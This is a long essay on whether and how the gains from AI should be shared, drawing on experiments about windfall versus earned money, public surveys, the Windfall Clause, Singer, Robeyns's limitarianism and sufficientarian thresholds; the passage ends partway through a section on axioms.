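Jackson and Kanik assume that people work the same amount whatever the tax, so in their model taxing a salary does no more damage than taxing rent. This convenient assumption removes the effect on work that distinguishes the two taxes in the rest of the literature.

*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) models a country that imports AI, as Britain largely does. The AI rent goes to a foreign owner as license fees, so taxes on company profits, robots or computing mostly miss it. A levy on domestic sales, or on the fees as they cross the border, does reach it. In most runs the rent stays at about an eighth of the economy, though Wossnig thinks it could double as AI companies gain pricing power.

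Even a levy that reaches the rent could do harm if it led AI companies to supply less. The levy would then also have fallen on income the companies needed to keep supplying AI, which by definition isn't rent, so the harm wouldn't contradict the economists' view that taxing rent is harmless.

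## Do people think windfalls should be shared more than earnings?

Most people think so, at least when the sums are small. In experiments, participants give away more of the money a researcher hands them than of money they have worked for. When they divide other people's pay, they are much more willing to even out a lottery win than a reward for better work. These attitudes matter because voters choose the governments that tax the AI windfall, and founders and staff choose what to give away. Both groups will act on their own sense of what counts as earned, although popular opinion can't settle the philosophical arguments about desert and luck.

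### Sharing one's own money

In the dictator game, a researcher gives one participant, the dictator, a sum of money to divide with a stranger, who has to accept the result. Dictators give away about a fifth on average, though a purely selfish one would keep everything. Even when nobody, including the researcher, can find out what a particular dictator did, about 40 percent share something.

Those dictators did nothing to get the money, but in *Hardnose the Dictator*, Cherry, Shogren and Frykblom (2002) made theirs earn it first by answering questions from a business school admission test. According to Carlsson, He and Martinsson (2012), in *Easy come, easy go*, only 15 to 20 percent of the dictators in that experiment kept everything when the money was a windfall, compared with 70 to 79 percent when they had earned it. When dictators had earned the money and were also completely anonymous,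 95 percent kept everything, and *Smile, Dictator, You're on Camera* (2017) gives 97 percent for the version with higher stakes. The anonymous result is a poor guide to how much AI founders would give, because their gifts are widely publicised.

Carlsson and colleagues ran an experiment with 211 students at Renmin University in Beijing in October 2008. Each student received 50 yuan, about $7, in ten small notes and could put any part of it in an envelope for a Chinese anti-poverty charity. Some received the money as a gift, and others earned it by answering a 20-minute questionnaire about plastic bags and the campus supermarket. Half of each group took part in a laboratory, and the other half met uniformed supermarket staff outside the shop and did not know they were in an experiment.

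| | Windfall | Earned |
|---|---|---|
| Average share donated, laboratory | 74% | 29% |
| Average share donated, supermarket | 37% | 19% |
| Students who donated all of it, laboratory | 61% | 7% |
| Students who donated all of it, supermarket | 14% | 2% |

The windfall raised giving in both places, mainly because more students gave everything. Among those who gave some but not all, average giving did not differ significantly between windfall and earned money. The amounts given were probably unusually high, because an earthquake had devastated Sichuan five months earlier and Chinese people gave thirteen times as much to charity in 2008 as in 2007, but this doesn't affect the comparison between windfall and earned money.

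The students' "earned" money was fairly generous pay. They received 50 yuan for twenty minutes' work, a twentieth of the roughly 1,000 yuan they lived on each month, and many would surely have filled in the questionnaire for less. Much of the payment was therefore economic rent, yet they held on to it as if it were wages. If founders think the same way, ten years of hard work may make all of the earlier founder's $500 million feel earned, including the $300 million of rent.

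### Which inequalities seem fair

Someone who keeps the money in a dictator game may think that is fair, or may simply want the money. Cappelen, Hole and colleagues tried to separate these motives in *The Pluralism of Fairness Ideals* (2007). They gave 96 first-year students at the Norwegian School of Economics 300 kroner each, about $50. Each student chose how much to invest, and chance determined whether the investment would double or quadruple. Each then proposed how to divide the total that they and another student had produced.

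Suppose one student invests 200 kroner and quadruples it to 800, while the other invests 100 and doubles it to 200. If $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the amounts invested, $a_1$ is the first student's rate of return and $X$ is the total of 1,000 kroner, three ideals of fairness give the first student different shares:

| Ideal | What it accepts | Fair share | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | No inequality | $X/2$ | 500 |
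| Liberal egalitarian | Inequality from choices, not from luck | $\frac{q_1}{q_1+q_2}X$ | 667 |
| Libertarian | All inequality in what people produce | $a_1 q_1$ | 800 |

The students offered the other person 27 percent on average, and 75 of the 96 offered less than any of the three ideals would require. Cappelen and colleagues therefore used a statistical model that allows for self-interest to estimate how many students held each ideal. They estimated that 43.5 percent were strict egalitarians, 38.1 percent liberal egalitarians and 18.4 percent libertarians. By this estimate, about four in five of these business school students thought that a student with a luckier rate of return should not keep all of the benefit.

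In the earlier example, twenty founders put in the same money and work, and one ended up with $500 million. Strict and liberal egalitarians would both give each founder $25 million, and libertarians would let the winner keep everything. But some liberal egalitarians might let the winner keep more than an equal share, because the founders chose to gamble, unlike the students, whose rates of return were set by chance before they invested.

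### Dividing other people's money

Experiments with spectators remove self-interest, because the person who decides gets none of the money. A spectator is also closer to the position of a voter. For the largest comparison, *Cutthroat Capitalism versus Cuddly Socialism*, Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden (2020) recruited 1,000 Americans and 1,000 Norwegians. Each spectator decided the pay of two real workers who had done the same small online task. One worker was due $6 and the other nothing, and the spectator could move any part of the $6 to the other worker.

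The researchers told some spectators that the worker with the $6 had won a lottery, and others that this worker had been more productive. A third version also used a lottery, but every dollar given to the loser cost the winner two, so an equal split left each worker with $2.

| | United States | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Split equally after a lottery | 53.5% | 78.4% |
| Split equally after a lottery, at a cost | 58.1% | 76.0% |
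| Split equally when the better worker had the $6 | 15.3% | 35.6% |
| Left everything to the lottery winner | 29.4% | 13.8% |

Almås and colleagues estimate that 37.5 percent of Americans and 42.5 percent of Norwegians are meritocrats, who accept a gap that comes from better work but not one that comes from luck. This was the most common view in both countries. They classify people as egalitarians if they split the money equally even when one worker was more productive, and as libertarians if they leave everything to a lottery winner.

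Americans and Norwegians outside that group disagree sharply. Nearly three in ten Americans saw no need to redistribute winnings from a pure lottery, and more than a third of Norwegians wouldn't reward better work. The gap between the countries was wider than the gap between conservatives and others within either one. Basing a principle of justice for AI wealth on these answers would require choosing whose answers to count.

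Spectators gave little weight to the cost of sharing, even when an equal split destroyed a third of the money. This is only limited support for taxing the windfall heavily, because the experiment left out the main economic objection, that a high enough tax can discourage founders from working. The workers did not know the pay in advance, so the spectators' decisions could not affect their effort.

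People's choices about how to divide $6 seem to reflect their political views to some extent. Spectators who left the workers with more unequal pay were also more likely to oppose equalizing incomes in society, and 73 percent of Americans in a follow-up study said their view of fairness was very or moderately important to how they voted.

The bigger problem is that a founder's gain mixes effort and luck, while spectators in this experiment saw one or the other. They also knew which worker was more productive, but not by how much or whether the difference came from talent or effort. *Are Elites Meritocratic and Efficiency-Seeking?* (2025) comes closer to the founder's case by having two workers compete for a fixed prize and varying the probability that chance decides the winner. The spectators were MBA students, who left pay more unequal than ordinary Americans did and cared far more about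 the cost of redistribution. Founders and investors are probably more like MBA students than like the general public, so they may choose to give less than most people would think fair.

### Money made with AI

People seem to think that income made with AI is less deserved. Niszczota and Grützner (2026), in *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, paid British participants 20 pence for each of five grids in which they counted a particular emoji correctly. Some could press a button to see an AI model's answer, which was always right. A second group of 491 people, broadly representative of the UK, then saw how often each worker had pressed the button. Every worker they judged had a perfect score and so had earned a £1 bonus. They could spend some of their own 40 pence to destroy that bonus, paying one penny for every five destroyed, and they gained nothing by doing so.

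On average, participants destroyed about 10 percent of the bonus when the worker had not used AI, 25 percent when the worker had used it for three of the five grids, and 36 percent when the worker had used it for all five. Half of them destroyed 20 percent or less in that last case, so a minority who destroyed much more raised the average. Workers who reported that they had not used AI lost slightly more than workers whose record proved it, which suggests that some participants did not believe them. Participants who often use AI were less inclined to punish heavier use, so the penalty may shrink as AI becomes more common.

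*The AI Penalty* (Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2026) found the same tendency in pay. Across 13 studies with 4,956 participants, people consistently paid workers less if the workers had used AI, both in imagined cases and in real payments to gig workers. They did so partly because they thought these workers had made less effort.

Neither result transfers easily to the AI windfall. The money that participants destroyed in the British experiment went to nobody, so the experiment shows that they disapproved of the income but not that they wanted it shared. AI founders have also usually worked very long hours, which people who dislike shortcuts might count in their favor. The objection about effort applies better to shareholders who held their shares while the price rose. There doesn't seem to be any experiment yet in which participants judge the gains of AI founders, investors or companies,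 or compare them with equally large fortunes from other industries.

### Surveys on sharing the gains

In June 2026, the research firm Verasight surveyed 1,690 American adults and found that 69 percent supported "forcing" AI companies to transfer half of their stock to a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund, according to Financial Express' *Tech layoffs are surging*. Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed such a transfer that month in the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act. Support fell to 64 percent when the question attributed the idea to Sanders, according to the Swedish report *Amerikaner stöttar förslag om att tvinga till sig AI-aktier* in Realtid.

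The half that Sanders would transfer is ten times the share that Anthropic has put into its own fund. He expects the transfer to raise about $7 trillion, which implies that the companies covered would be worth about $14 trillion. OpenAI and Anthropic together were worth less than $2 trillion this spring, so most of the money would have to come from larger companies whose value depends only partly on AI.

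A transfer of this kind also treats windfalls and other gains alike. The founder in the earlier example would lose $250 million and keep $250 million, which is more than the $200 million that made the gamble worthwhile. Someone who had bought shares at $500 the day before would lose half of their money without having made any gain. So the survey is evidence that Americans want a large public share in AI companies, but much weaker evidence that they have windfalls in mind. To find out, a pollster would have to ask the same question about other businesses, such as oil companies and banks.

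Critics also dispute the survey's wording, according to TuttoTech's *Nazionalizzare metà delle big IA, due americani su tre sono d'accordo* (2026). The word "forcing" seems more likely to lower support than raise it, but respondents may not have considered the likely drawbacks. The critics argue that taking half of a company's capital would discourage investment and push AI development abroad. Realtid also reports that people who want stricter regulation worry that a government with a large stake in AI companies would have a financial reason to regulate them leniently.

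CSAIP's *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026) describes a more demanding survey. CSAIP, which works on policies for sharing AI's gains, tested 79 ideas with the polling firm Blue Rose Research, including taxes on AI, a sovereign wealth fund, payments to people for their data and insurance against lost wages. Respondents saw arguments for and against, and CSAIP ranks the policies because it considers popularity relative. It found no consensus on what to do, and it warns that some of the policies big enough to address the problem "face an uphill battle" with the public.

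## How much of the windfall should be given up?

In a Verasight survey, 69 percent of Americans said AI companies should hand over half of their stock, but that figure came with no stated principle. Philosophers and policy researchers have proposed principles for setting the share, under which the same founder would give up anywhere from nothing to nearly everything.

### The Windfall Clause

O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) proposed in *The Windfall Clause* that AI companies sign a contract, years before any of them earns extreme profits, to donate part of any such profits. The group worked at the University of Oxford, and OpenAI was among its funders. Cullen O'Keefe explained in Future of Life Institute's *Distributing the Benefits of AI via the Windfall Clause with Cullen O'Keefe* (2020) that the name comes from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*.

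The clause measures a company's yearly pre-tax profit as a share of gross world product, the combined output of all countries. Only profit above 1 percent of world output counts as a windfall, a far higher bar than earning economic rent. The obligation works like an income tax, with each rate applying only to the profit inside its bracket. The dollar column below assumes world output of $120 trillion, roughly today's level.

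| Profit as a share of world output | In today's dollars | Share of the profit in this bracket to donate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1% | Up to $120 billion | 0% |
| 0.1 to 1% | $120 billion to $1.2 trillion | 1% |
| 1 to 10% | $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion | 20% |
| Above 10% | Above $12 trillion | 50% |

Suppose a company makes a profit of $2.4 trillion in a year, equal to 2 percent of world output. It owes nothing on the first $120 billion. It owes 1 percent on the next $1,080 billion, or $10.8 billion, and 20 percent on the remaining $1,200 billion, or $240 billion. The total is about $251 billion, a little over 10 percent of its profit. O'Keefe and colleagues offered these brackets as an illustration and were not very confident that companies should adopt the clause.

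A company might sign a windfall clause because a promise about a distant and unlikely event costs little. O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a company with a 1 percent chance of owing $488 billion a year from 2060 onward. Discounted at 10 percent a year, that promise has an expected cost today of about $650 million, some 60 percent more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. They argue that the low cost also makes the clause legal, since Delaware courts judge directors by what was reasonable at the time of the decision. But the cost climbs quickly as the windfall becomes closer and more likely. With a 10 percent chance of the same payments starting in five years, the promise would cost about $290 billion, and directors would struggle to defend it as a modest gift. O'Keefe and colleagues anticipated this and called the project time-sensitive.

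O'Keefe and colleagues left open most of how the money would be spent, but they wanted it to do as much good per dollar as possible, under rules that stop insiders from steering it. For example, at least two people might have to approve each payment. Since the clause is meant to benefit everyone, they thought everyone should have some voice, perhaps by electing some of the people who decide. The companies would need some influence too, or they wouldn't sign. O'Keefe and colleagues assumed the money should go worldwide but didn't settle whether each country or each person should get an equal share. They liked cash payments but advised against relying on them alone, because the charity evaluator GiveWell rated some health programs, such as malaria prevention, as more cost-effective. One of their sketches is a Windfall Trust, which *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (2026) describes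 as a trust for all living people.

### Why no company owes anything under it

No leading AI developer seems to have signed such a clause, and OpenAI and Anthropic would owe nothing even if they had. Anthropic reported an operating loss of $567 million for the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune. OpenAI's spending will probably exceed its income by about $45 billion this year and about $40 billion in 2027, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026). It expects $105 billion in revenue next year, which would fall short of the second bracket even if all of it were profit. Alphabet is the exception among AI developers. It earned around $160 billion before tax in 2025, so it would owe something like $400 million, about a quarter of one percent of its profit.

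The gains of 2026 came as share value rather than profits. Investors pay today for profits they expect years from now, so Anthropic's seven co-founders could hold about $140 billion in stock while their company was losing money. A clause based on profits doesn't cover those gains.

It may also pay out too late for workers. In Jackson and Kanik's model, a monopolist's early profit can't cover displaced workers' lost wages. Once companies start to adopt AI, doubling a small productivity gain doubles the lost wages and roughly quadruples the profit, but the profit starts from a much smaller base.

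O'Keefe and colleagues considered basing the obligation on market value, which they thought especially promising, or having companies pay it in shares. Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund is close to a mixture of the two, but a large difference is that its board may decline to add shares. If the brackets in the table applied to Anthropic's market value at the offer price, about $1.4 trillion, the company would owe $52 billion, or 3.7 percent of itself. It has put in 5 percent. At the fund's first step, $124.50 a share, the company would owe about 9 percent under the brackets, compared with the 7 percent it would have put in if the board added the optional shares. The comparison is rough because the brackets were designed for a year's profit, and a company's market value is usually many times that.

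The closest an AI company has come to adopting a windfall clause was OpenAI's cap on investors' returns. Microsoft was to receive no more than 100 times its initial $1 billion, and anything beyond the caps would go to the nonprofit. In late 2024 other investors put in $6.6 billion on the condition that the money would turn into debt unless OpenAI became a more ordinary for-profit company without caps, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI drops 'safely' from mission as new structure tests AI's loyalties*. OpenAI removed the caps a year later. The nonprofit received shares and a right to more if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

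In *Jan Leike on the Windfall Clause*, the AI safety researcher worried in 2020 about a different way out. He pointed out that a company about to hand over $10 trillion could rationally spend nearly that much on lawyers to avoid it, while the people drafting the clause might have $10 million to spend. A commenter replied that legal spending has diminishing returns. That seems right, but the OpenAI case suggests a company may not need a loophole if its investors and the charity can renegotiate the terms.

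*A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the chief executive would in practice choose the beneficiaries, so the clause would take profits from many shareholders and give the executive a vast fund for favorite causes. Rival executives would then have more reason to race. Naming the same beneficiaries in every company's contract would remove much of the problem.

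*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion with a model of two rivals. Each has reason to release a dangerous system early if the winner takes everything, but not if they split the gains equally. But O'Keefe and colleagues would send the money to the public, not to the losing company, and the winner would still keep nine tenths of its profits if they reached 2 percent of world output.

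### Singer and the drowning child

The Windfall Clause binds companies and does not cover what a founder owes. Peter Singer's *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972), written while millions of refugees from East Bengal lacked food and shelter, is about individuals' obligations. It argues that a man who walks past a shallow pond and sees a child drowning ought to wade in, even though it will ruin his clothes.

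Singer starts from the premise that suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad. He argues that people ought to prevent something bad if they can do so with a small enough sacrifice, whether the victim is ten yards away or on another continent, and whether or not many others could also help. Since donations can prevent such deaths, he concludes that people in rich countries have a duty to donate, and that failing to do so is wrong in the same way as walking past a child drowning in a pond.

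How much people must give depends on what counts as a small enough sacrifice. In the strong version of Singer's principle, which he preferred, they must give unless they would sacrifice something of comparable moral importance. They must keep giving until giving more would hurt them or their dependents as much as it helped the recipients. In the weak version, they may stop once giving more would mean sacrificing anything morally significant.

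Most objections to Singer are about how much he asks of ordinary people. A nurse who followed the strong version would have little left for hobbies or her children's education. That objection has almost no force for an Anthropic co-founder, who would still have $4 billion after giving away 80 percent of $20 billion. It is hard to name anything morally significant the co-founder would lose by giving away another $3.9 billion. At $5,000 per life saved, a common estimate for the best malaria programs, that money could save 780,000 children, though the cost per life would certainly rise at that scale.

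The philosopher Liam Murphy has argued that people need to do only their fair share, meaning what they would owe if everyone else did their part. Singer's defenders can reply that if two bystanders see two children drowning and one walks away, the other should still save both. This seems convincing in the drowning case, but less obvious when making up for others' refusal would cost a person most of what they own. Again, though, a billionaire is in a poor position to raise that objection.

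In *The Life You Can Save* (2009), Singer proposed a much milder public standard, which starts at 5 percent of income for the well-off and rises to a third of any income above roughly $10 million. He chose a modest rule because he thought more people would follow it, but he believes people owe more than it requires. Neither the rule nor his more demanding view depends on where the money came from, so a founder's $300 million of rent counts the same as $200 million of compensation for risk.

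### Robeyns and the riches line

In *Having Too Much* (2017), Ingrid Robeyns, a philosopher at Utrecht University, set out limitarianism, the view that nobody should hold wealth above an upper limit. She draws this limit, the riches line, at the point where a person has all the money that could contribute to a fully flourishing life. People below the line, such as a typical nurse, would not have to give up anything. She holds that wealth above it has no moral weight for its holder, since by definition it can't make that person's life go better, so even a small benefit to someone else outweighs the loss.

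Her first argument is that extreme wealth threatens democracy, because very rich people can turn money into political power by funding parties, hiring lobbyists, buying newspapers and paying for research that suits them. Campaign finance rules block only some of these routes, so protecting political equality requires limiting the fortunes themselves. Her second argument is that surplus wealth could meet urgent unmet needs, such as those of people in extreme poverty, or help solve collective problems such as climate change. If every urgent need were met, this second argument would no longer justify a limit, but the democratic argument still would.

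In *Limitarianism* (2024), Robeyns suggests a political limit of about $10 million per person, which governments should aim for, and an ethical limit of about $1 million, which people should set for themselves. Under the political limit, the founder in the earlier example would give up $490 million of the $500 million.

The $10 million line can be criticized as arbitrary, since nothing important changes in a person's life between $9.9 million and $10.1 million. Robeyns can answer that poverty lines have the same defect and governments still find them useful. The exact figure makes almost no difference to somebody with $20 billion, though it would matter to somebody with $11 million.

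Incentives are a harder problem. If the founder could keep at most $10 million, a one in twenty chance of success would be worth $500,000 on average. That is a twentieth of what it took to persuade the founder to start the company, so there would be no company and no wealth to share. Robeyns accepts that if a 100 percent tax above the limit raised less money than a lower rate, the argument from urgent needs would favor the lower rate, though the democratic argument might still support the full one. She also thinks that people work for recognition and for the work itself. Anthropic's co-founders are some evidence for this, since they have kept running the company after promising to give away four fifths of their shares. But the remaining fifth is worth billions, so their example doesn't show what founders would do under a $10 million limit.

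Other philosophers doubt that limitarianism adds anything. Robert Huseby argued in *The Limits of Limitarianism* (2022) that concern for people who lack enough, together with the bad effects of inequality, already supports taking money from the very rich, without any claim that a person can have too much. Robeyns replied that limitarianism is meant as a rule for the present world that people with different theories of justice can support, not as a complete theory of its own. This seems fair, but it means that the case for the riches line rests mostly on other principles. If those principles favored leaving a founder with $50 million for the sake of incentives, the line itself would offer little reason to object.

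### Does investing do more good than giving?

The steel magnate Andrew Carnegie thought it a disgrace to die rich. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, had pledged to give away most of his fortune, but he told CNBC this year that the value to society of his for-profit companies "will be much, much larger" than the good he does through charity, according to Semafor. Elon Musk quickly agreed.

Bezos may well be right about the totals. If innovators keep only about 2 percent of the value they create, as Nordhaus estimated, a successful company does a great deal of good for its customers. But the companies already exist, so a founder's decision should depend on the effect of the next billion dollars. When Bezos sells a billion dollars of Amazon stock and gives the money away, Amazon loses nothing, because another investor now owns the shares. The buyer's billion does come out of some other investment,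 so the gift should be compared with an ordinary investment, not with Amazon.

It is difficult for an investment to do as much good as a gift to very poor people. Suppose the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to a person's income, so that it does fifty times as much good for someone living on $1,000 a year as for someone on $50,000. An investment that mainly benefits people on $50,000 would then have to create $50 of value for every dollar put in to match the gift. Some innovations have probably done that, but an investor can't count on picking them. A badly run charity, though, could easily do worse than an ordinary investment, and the investor John Arnold told Semafor that philanthropists wait much longer than businesses to learn whether something has worked.

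The argument is stronger for cash inside the company. A developer burning $45 billion a year has to borrow or sell stock to replace every dollar it donates. Donating shares avoids that problem but shrinks the other shareholders' part of the company.

### What 5, 26 and 80 percent are shares of

| Commitment | What the percentage is a share of | As a share of the whole company |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, 5% | All Anthropic shares, counting options and similar claims | 5% |
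| Anthropic's co-founders, 80% | The seven co-founders' own shares | 8% |
| OpenAI Foundation, 26% | All shares of OpenAI's for-profit company in October 2025 | 26% |

The largest percentage is therefore a much smaller share of the company than it sounds. News reports also differ on what it covers. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock* describes the co-founders' pledge as 80 percent of their wealth, and The Straits Times as 80 percent of their equity. The two amounts are probably close for now, because most of the founders' wealth is in Anthropic, but they will differ more if the founders' other investments grow.

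OpenAI's 26 percent is the largest share of a company but the hardest to call a gift. The charity still controls the company, but it now holds about a quarter of the stock instead of a right to all profits above the investors' caps. Transformer reports that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz argued a sale at fair value would have left the charity with more than half. If he is right, the public gave up some value in the deal.

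According to a Financial Times report cited by Avcioglu (2026) in *OpenAI proposes 5% stake for US government amid Washington pressure*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also suggested giving the US government a 5 percent stake in the company, worth about $43 billion, with the other leading developers doing the same. Alphabet has no equity pledge tied to AI, but when it listed as Google in 2004 it promised its foundation about 1 percent of its equity and profits. O'Keefe and colleagues report that it kept this promise the next year.

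The table below applies each view to one Anthropic co-founder with $20 billion in shares, ignoring taxes.

| View | Gives up | Keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause | Nothing, since it binds only companies | $20 billion |
| Singer's public scale, if the founder sold everything in one year | $6.7 billion | $13.3 billion |
| The co-founders' own pledge | $16 billion | $4 billion |
| Giving up all economic rent | $18 billion | $2 billion |
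| Limitarianism with a $10 million line | $19.99 billion | $10 million |
| Singer's weak version | Nearly everything | Enough to avoid any morally significant loss |
| Singer's strong version | Nearly everything | Little more than the people helped |

The row on economic rent is calculated as if the founder would have joined for a stake with an expected value of $100 million and a one-in-twenty chance of paying off. Even these cautious figures leave the founder with half as much as the pledge does. So the incentive objection is a good reason to reject a $10 million limit on founders, but it doesn't justify stopping at 80 percent.

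The pledge is more demanding than Singer's public scale and far exceeds what most rich people give. Robeyns would still object to how the founders might carry it out. A co-founder could put all but $10 million into a private foundation, spend all the money on urgent needs, and keep the power to decide which needs count as urgent. That would satisfy her second argument but barely address the democratic one.

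## What does it mean to give everyone enough?

Huseby thought that concern for people who lack enough made Robeyns's limit on riches unnecessary. The theory built on that concern, sufficientarianism, holds that what matters most is that everyone has enough. A sufficientarian objects to a founder's $20 billion because other people live below some line and the money could bring them up to it, not because the fortune is large or mostly rent.

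### Two claims in one doctrine

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the view its modern form in *Equality as a Moral Ideal* (1987). He imagines ten people who each need five units of some resource, such as a medicine, to survive, but only forty units exist. If each person got four units, all ten would die, while giving five units each to eight people would save eight. So equality can't be what matters most here. Frankfurt argues that if everyone had enough, it would be "of no moral consequence whether some had ...".

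In *Why Sufficiency Is Not Enough* (2007), Paula Casal separated two claims in this doctrine. The positive thesis is that it matters greatly for people to live above a certain threshold, and the negative thesis is that principles such as equality no longer apply above it. Most egalitarians can accept the positive thesis, and it is enough to support giving AI money to people in extreme poverty. The negative thesis is much more contentious. It implies that once everyone has enough, the gap between a nurse on $80,000 a year and an Anthropic co-founder is not unjust in itself. Frankfurt could still object to the gap's effects, for example if the co-founder's money bought political power.

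The best-known argument for the negative thesis is in Crisp's *Equality, Priority, and Compassion* (2003). In his example, ten rich people in Beverly Hills have a well-being of 80 on a scale of about 100, and 10,000 super-rich people have 90. A donor can give fine wine to the ten, raising each to 82, or to the 10,000, raising each to 92. Crisp finds it absurd to favor the ten for being slightly worse off, and sees no reason to favor them even if the two groups were the same size.

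Crisp explains this with an impartial spectator who imagines being in each person's place and feels compassion for those who are badly off. This compassion stops at a threshold, though ordinary goodwill does not. Anyone below the threshold has absolute priority over everyone above it, except where the benefit is trivial. Among people below it, a benefit counts for more the worse off the recipient is. Crisp accepts the harsh consequence that, if the threshold is 25, the spectator would raise one person from 22 to 24 before raising any number of people from 26 to 100.

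The wine example shows at most that priority fades somewhere below 80, which has little bearing on a person living on $1,150 a year. The doctrine faces a general difficulty in setting the line. Its positive thesis is most convincing when the line is low, because almost everyone agrees that hunger is urgent, but its negative thesis is convincing only when the line is high. Crisp sets his line high, at about eighty years of high-quality life, and by that standard most people alive today probably lack enough.

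### Where to draw the line

The World Bank's extreme poverty line is about $3 a day, or roughly $1,100 a year, in dollars adjusted for local prices. This is close to the typical national poverty line of the world's poorest countries. The line is easy to use because a survey can identify who falls below it and a cash payment can bring them up to it. But it measures only income, so someone above it on $1,150 a year may still have no clean water or clinic within reach.

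Len Doyal and Ian Gough started instead from what people need to function at all. They named two basic needs, physical health and autonomy, meaning the ability to deliberate and make decisions. *Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making* (Kuppler, Kern and colleagues, 2021) lists what Doyal and Gough thought people require to meet these needs, including nutritious food, clean water, protective housing, health care, schooling, safe childbirth, economic security and close relationships. A donor can pay for most of these, but hardly for close relationships. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson goes further, arguing that everyone should have enough to take part in society as an equal, free from coercion and domination.

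Martha Nussbaum lists ten capabilities, which are things a person is really able to do or be. They include life, bodily health, play and control over one's environment, and each has its own threshold. A woman with a good income but no legal right to own land is below the threshold for control over her environment, and doing well on the other nine doesn't make up for it. Timmer (2021), in *Justice, Thresholds, and the Three Claims of Sufficientarianism*, points out that Nussbaum's theory doesn't settle whom to help first when one person lacks health and another lacks control over their environment, because the two capabilities have no common measure. A foundation with a fixed budget would need another way to choose.

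Frankfurt held that people have enough money if they are content, or could reasonably be content, with having no more than they have. They may still be unhappy, as long as their distress doesn't come from having too little money. As *Is Harry Frankfurt's 'Doctrine of Sufficiency' Sufficient?* (2016) explains, how much is enough may vary with a person's aims and circumstances. The word "reasonably" keeps a farmer on $900 who has learned to expect nothing better from counting as having enough, and a millionaire who longs for a yacht from counting as poor. But somebody has to decide which wishes are reasonable, and Frankfurt's definition offers little help.

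These lines are so far apart that choosing among them matters more than most of the arguments about the principle itself. Suppose AI cuts a German translator's income from $60,000 to $25,000. The new income is more than twenty times the extreme poverty line and, with public health care and schools, probably above Doyal and Gough's line as well. The contentment line is the only one of the four under which the translator would clearly have a claim, and only if the translator could not reasonably be content with $25,000.

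### Should the line rise as AI makes people richer?

Many rich countries set their poverty line as a share of the median income. Suppose the line is 60 percent of a median of $1,600, or $960, and AI doubles every income in the country. A person who went from $900 to $1,800 can now eat properly, but they are still counted as poor because the line has moved to $1,920. With a line fixed at $1,100, they would have escaped poverty. If the line were tied to the average income instead, AI could double it by enriching only a few founders, even though the poor would need no more than before.

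In *Poor, Relatively Speaking* (1983), the economist Amartya Sen combined what is sensible in both views. He argued that what people must be able to do stays fixed, but the income they need to do it depends on their society. Adam Smith had observed that a day laborer in eighteenth-century Britain would be ashamed to appear in public without a linen shirt, although the Greeks and Romans had lived comfortably without linen. If employers and public offices come to deal with people mainly through AI assistants, a person without one may be shut out in the same way, and the income they need will rise. It could also fall if AI makes tutoring and medical advice nearly free.

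Crisp asked whether the spectator's threshold would be higher if trillions of beings elsewhere lived far better than anyone on Earth. He found it hard to say, but his intuition was that eighty good years would still be enough. Cholewa, in *Sufficient Level and Beverly Hills*, prefers two thresholds, a fixed one like Crisp's and a moving one that reflects relative fairness. For a fund that spends across the world, the fixed threshold seems better for deciding who should get money first, because under a moving one, growth in rich countries could draw money away from hungry people.

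### Counting people and adding up shortfalls

"Everyone should have enough" tells a donor what to aim for, but not which step to take first when the money won't reach everyone. Two simple rules for this use the same information. Let $x_i$ be person $i$'s income and $z$ the line. One rule is to make the number of people at or above the line as large as possible. The other is to make the total shortfall as small as possible:

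$$N=\#\{i : x_i \ge z\}, \qquad G=\sum_i \max(0,\; z-x_i).$$

Suppose the line is $1,100 a year, and 500,000 people live on $900 and another 500,000 on $300. The total shortfall is $500 million, with $100 million among the people on $900 and $400 million among those on $300. A donor with $100 million can give $200 to each person on $900 or to each person on $300. The table adds a third option, giving $800 each to a quarter of the people on $300.

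| Use of the $100 million | People brought to the line | Fall in total shortfall | Largest shortfall left |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 each to 500,000 people on $900 | 500,000 | $100 million | $800 |
| $200 each to 500,000 people on $300 | 0 | $100 million | $600 |
| $800 each to 125,000 people on $300 | 125,000 | $100 million | $800 |

Counting the people who reach the line favors the gift to people on $900. It assigns no value to raising 500,000 people from $300 to $500, although that might be the difference between one meal a day and two. Adding up shortfalls makes all three uses equally good. Small changes in the line also affect the two rules differently. If the line were $1,101, the gift to people on $900 would bring nobody up to it, instead of 500,000 people. If it were $1,000, those people would need only $100 each, so half the gift would go beyond the line and adding up shortfalls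 would favor the people on $300.

Neither rule protects the poorest very well. Suppose somebody took $200 from a person with $300 and gave it to a person with $900. One more person would have enough and the total shortfall would stay the same, so the transfer would be an improvement under one rule and neutral under the other. Crisp would object, because he thinks a benefit matters more the worse off the recipient is, which is the central idea of prioritarianism.

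### What the axioms show

Economists have recently studied which basic conditions, or axioms, lead to these rules. In *Sufficientarianism*, Alcantud, Mariotti and Veneziani (2022) measure well-being from 0 to 1 and assume that the ranking of outcomes is complete and consistent. They prove that four conditions together are then equivalent to ranking outcomes by how many people have enough.

- Monotonicity: an outcome is at least as good as another if some people are better off in it and nobody is worse off.
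- Separability: people who fare the same in both outcomes don't affect which is better.
- Prioritarian threshold: at some level, having everyone there is better than having one person below it, however well off all the others are.
- Absolute individual improvement: if one outcome is better than another, raising one person in it to the very top can't make it the worse of the two, whatever happens to that person in the other.

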